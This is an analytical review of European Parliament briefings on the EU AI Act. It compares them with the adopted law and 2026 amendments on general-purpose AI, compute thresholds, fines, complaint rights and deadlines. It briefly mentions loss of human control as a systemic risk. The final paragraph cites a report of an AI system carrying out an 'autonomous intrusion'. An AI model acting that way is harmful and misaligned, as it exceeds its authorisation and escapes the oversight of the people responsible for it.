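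Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, would also have to build in safeguards against illegal content, publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training, and meet a disclosure requirement. Both Madiega and Parliament's official summary describe this requirement as telling people that AI generated the content. The amendment itself is narrower, referring only to the rule that people must know when they are interacting with an AI system. A chatbot that identified itself as a machine could satisfy that rule even if a customer later published its text without a label.

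The model's provider would give companies further down the supply chain technical documentation and usable instructions. An employer that substantially modified a general-purpose system to screen CVs would become the provider of a high-risk system, as critics of the 2021 draft had feared, but the original provider would have to give the employer the documentation and the technical access or other help it needed to comply. The Council also required providers to share information, unless they had validly excluded high-risk uses.

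Madiega's summary of the open-source rules could have misled developers. It says that research and the development of free and open-source components would be "largely exempted", but omits that the exemption did not cover foundation models. Developers of those models would have had the same basic duties whether they gave the models away or sold access to them.

The Council presidency later compared the two approaches for the governments in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023), a note from late in the negotiations. The note concluded that the approaches covered different parts of the supply chain but seemed "motivated by the same concerns and objectives". Madiega's briefing does not make this comparison, though it contains the facts needed for one.

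### Enforcement and complaints

The Council kept the Commission's proposed AI Board, in which the member states are represented, and gave it more autonomy and more tasks. It also wanted a pool of independent experts to help with enforcement, and lower caps on fines for small companies. Madiega mentions only the Board and a simpler compliance framework.

Parliament replaced the Board with an AI Office, an independent EU body based in Brussels. Each country would have one vote on its management board, and the Commission would have a seat but no vote. The Office would issue guidance, mediate between national authorities and coordinate joint investigations. National authorities could request access to the models themselves, including foundation models. Madiega describes these powers accurately but does not explain that the AI Office was an alternative to the Council's Board, so members could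 have assumed the two plans were compatible.

The briefing is weakest on complaints. Madiega reports that Parliament wanted to strengthen people's right to complain and to receive explanations of high-risk decisions that significantly affected them. The Council had also added a complaint procedure, which was worded more widely in one respect. It let any person or organisation with reason to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, whereas Parliament's official summary describes a right for people who think a system "relating to him or her" breaks the law. Only Parliament's version included a right to an explanation.

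Madiega omits the Council's complaint procedure but keeps the 2021 criticism that affected people had no way to complain. The criticism was still true of the Commission's draft, but the Council and Parliament had both already acted on it.

### The policy debate in June 2023

A box headed "Policy debate latest issues" follows the two positions. Much of it concerns general-purpose AI: how to define it, how copyright law applies, how to audit large language models, and how to make foundation models comply with the AI Act. Madiega also mentions military uses and the need for lawmakers around the world to use the same terms.

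Madiega writes in the box that a risk of over-regulation "has been identified". The concern is that strict duties to assess and manage risk could discourage investment if they applied to foundation models and to small and medium-sized companies. Madiega does not say who identified this risk or estimate its cost. Parliament had just voted for duties of this kind, so members needed to know whether the warning came from companies that would have to comply or from independent researchers.

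Madiega then reports concerns that AI poses "societal-scale risks similar to nuclear weapons". The briefing links to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The signatories wanted governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The briefing does not mention extinction, which was the point of the statement.

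The box also notes that civil society organisations, AI experts and technology executives had called for a pause in AI development. According to the March note, the experts wanted to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither the Council nor Parliament included a pause in its position. The briefing instead mentions voluntary codes of conduct and an "AI Pact" as ways to limit the harms of generative AI until the EU's rules took effect.

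## The 2024 editions: the adopted law and its rules for general-purpose AI

In the March 2024 edition, Madiega summarises the single agreed text in about four pages, whereas the previous edition presented two competing positions. The September 2024 edition repeats the March summary almost word for word, so the two 2024 editions share nearly all their mistakes.

Neither mentions that the rules for foundation models were one of the main obstacles in the "protracted" negotiations. In a joint paper of November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead, arguing that the risk came from how people used AI rather than from the technology. Parliament's negotiators insisted on legal duties, and the December deal kept them but applied the heaviest only to the most capable models.

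### Parliament's powers after adoption

Most of the changes in the September edition are updates, such as the dates of signature and publication. The important addition is a sentence in which Madiega lists ways for members to supervise the Commission and the standards bodies, since the AI Act leaves many details to them. Members could revive Parliament's intergroup on AI, an informal group drawn from different parties. Parliament could also formally object to harmonised standards and to the Commission's delegated and implementing acts.

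The edition lists these objections together, although they differ greatly in strength. A delegated act changes or supplements parts of the law, and Parliament or the Council can block one by objecting within three months. If Parliament objects to an implementing act, the Commission must review its draft but may still adopt it. If Parliament objects to a harmonised standard, the Commission decides whether to keep it. Parliament can therefore stop the Commission from changing the computing threshold for the most capable models, which requires a delegated act, but it cannot stop a standard on how to test a hiring tool for bias.

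### Eight prohibitions and a filter

The Commission proposed four prohibitions, and the final text has eight. It keeps all four of Parliament's additions, most of them in a narrower form. The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban on inferring emotions covers workplaces and education but no longer policing or borders, and it has medical and safety exceptions. Parliament did not get a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, and the exceptions for police are close to those in the Commission's draft. Neither edition mentions that police normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

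The deal also added what Madiega calls a "filter provision". A system with a use on the high-risk list escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. An endnote gives four situations in which this applies:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
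- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Madiega credits the filter to Parliament, although the Council had proposed its own exclusion for "purely accessory" outputs. The CV-screening tool would probably remain high-risk despite the filter, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and ranking applicants by their personal data is profiling. The company could no longer avoid that classification by arguing that its tool merely prepares a recruiter's decision.

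### Duties for every general-purpose model

The term "foundation model" disappeared during the negotiations. The AI Act instead regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems. The Act keeps Parliament's distinction between these models and the systems built on them.

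Madiega makes one training method part of the definition: "self-supervision at scale", in which a model learns from large amounts of unlabelled data, for instance by predicting the next word. The legal definition, quoted in *AI Act Documents*, puts the words "including where" before this phrase. Self-supervision is therefore an example rather than a condition, so a developer could not avoid the rules by training a general model another way.

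Every provider of a GPAI model must:

- write technical documentation and keep it up to date;
- give information to companies that build AI systems on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

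As in Parliament's text, a company that builds a CV-screening tool on someone else's model is still responsible for it as a high-risk system.

The editions misstate the copyright duty. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rights holder has opted out. Article 53 requires GPAI providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting those opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. According to Madiega, the policy should serve "to carry out lawful text- and data-mining exceptions", with watermarking as an example of the technology. This wording makes a duty to respect refusals sound closer to a permission to mine. Watermarking is also a poor example, because it mainly helps people recognise AI-generated output, which a separate article covers. Software that detects a website's machine-readable instruction not to copy its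 pages would be a much better example.

Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, which Madiega describes as disclosing technical documentation. Their providers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. Parliament's 2023 text had no such exemption for foundation models, so the final deal was better for developers of smaller open models.

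### Extra duties for systemic risk

The strictest rules apply to GPAI models with "high-impact capabilities", which could cause large-scale harm. Madiega mentions effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives more specific examples, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

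The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The editions mention the presumption but not this chance to rebut it.

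Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack, and record and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. Madiega covers these duties but omits Article 55's requirement to evaluate the model and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. This is a serious omission because providers need to look for risks before they can do much to reduce them.

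Codes of practice fill in the detail, and providers can follow one to demonstrate compliance. A harmonised standard has more legal force because it gives providers who follow it a presumption of conformity. Providers who use neither must show that they comply by other adequate means.

### The 10^25 threshold

A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. Both 2024 editions get the unit wrong. Madiega explains FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second" and adds in an endnote that they measure a computer's processing speed. The mistake is easy to make because engineers do use FLOPS for speed, but the law refers to the total computation used in training, which the recital in *AI Act Documents* calls the "cumulative amount of computation".

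Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the company would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the threshold were instead a speed of 10^25 operations a second, reaching it would take 25 billion such chips running at once, or about three for every person on Earth, and no developer would ever have to notify the Commission.

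A company cannot avoid the threshold by training more slowly, as it could if the threshold were a limit on computing speed. Using 1,000 chips instead of 10,000 would stretch the same training run to about 290 days, but the total computation would stay the same.

The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls estimates based on chips "hardware-based". It also describes a method based on a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data, then by six. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The collection also discusses how hard it is to verify training runs, including undeclared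 ones.

Both editions report the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's view that the threshold is too high, but give neither his reasons nor an alternative figure. Two reasons seem likely. A model just below the threshold has only the basic duties by default, even if millions of people use it. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so a fixed threshold may miss models that would once have exceeded it.

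However, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An endnote lists some of the criteria, including the number of users and the model's degree of autonomy. How much Hacker's objection matters depends on how willing the Commission is to designate smaller models. The threshold is also fairly low compared with one that Madiega cites from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26, ten times higher. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

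### Fines and individual rights

The editions give one example of a fine, a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 99, this maximum applies to banned practices. Madiega says it also applies to breaches of "requirements on data", but a provider that breaks the data rules for high-risk systems faces a maximum of €15 million or 3%. The Commission's 2021 draft put both kinds of breach in the top tier of fines, which may explain the error. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum for breaking the data rules is €300 million, not €700 million.

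The 2024 editions omit the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI, although the rules for general-purpose AI were the main new element of the final text. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In a more consequential omission, neither edition mentions that the adopted law gave people on whom organisations use AI a right to complain. Both repeat the 2021 criticism that these people had no such right. The right, in Article 85, is as wide as the one the Council had proposed. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could ask the employer what role the CV tool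 played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Madiega had reported Parliament's plans for both rights in June 2023, so the older edition informed members better on this point. The omission also makes the newer academic views harder to judge. The 2024 editions report that Helberger and colleagues wanted the AI Act to include additional rights for citizens, but a reader cannot tell what those rights would be additional to. Part of the 2021 criticism still applies, because Ebers and colleagues had wanted people to be able to sue and neither article provides a right to compensation.

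### Deadlines then and now

The September 2024 edition gave January 2025 as the expected date for European standards for high-risk AI, but the standards were late. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that many countries were also slow to appoint the authorities to enforce the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start only once standards or other compliance tools were available, with a latest possible start date for each group of systems.

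Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and turned the latest dates into fixed ones, as the technology trade association CCIA Europe had asked. Companies now know when the rules will start, but they may have to comply without standards if the standards bodies are late again. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the high-risk rules for listed uses would have begun to apply.

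The table compares the September 2024 edition with the law as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rules | September 2024 edition | Now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original prohibitions | 6 months after entry into force (February 2025) | 2 February 2025 |
| Two new prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of GPAI providers | 12 months (August 2025) | 2 August 2025 |
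| Fines for GPAI providers | 12 months, with other penalties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas | 24 months (August 2026) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 36 months (August 2027) | 2 August 2028 |

The difference in the row on GPAI fines arises because Madiega missed an exception in the original law, which already delayed those fines until August 2026. The Omnibus did not cause it. The editions also omit the August 2027 compliance deadline for providers of models already on the market before August 2025.

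The two new prohibitions cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Omnibus also gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, two months less than the Commission had proposed.

For the CV-screening company, the delay could last more than sixteen months, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they take effect. A tool on sale before 2 December 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Niestadt reports that the consumer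 organisation BEUC objected to the delay. Applicants ranked by the tool in the meantime will have less protection, and it is unclear how far they can use the right to an explanation before the high-risk rules apply.

### The code of practice and enforcement

The September 2024 edition expected the code of practice for GPAI within nine months of the law's entry into force, by May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, while Meta declined to sign that summer. The Commission states on its AI Act Service Desk that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it, but this is the regulator's own description and does not show how well any company complies.

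Madiega writes in the 2024 editions that the Commission may approve a code of practice through an implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The Omnibus has since removed this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and providers can rely on a code it finds adequate. Because this process no longer involves an implementing act, Parliament has lost one of the occasions for objecting that Madiega pointed out to members in the September edition.

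The AI Office began enforcing the GPAI rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine models, require providers to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers before using its formal powers.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints. According to the European Commission, anyone can report a suspected breach by the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises, and companies that build on GPAI models can report the models' providers. People already disagree about whether dialogue will be enough. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, criticising Europe's "silence" after an AI system carried out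 an autonomous intrusion days before the new powers took effect.
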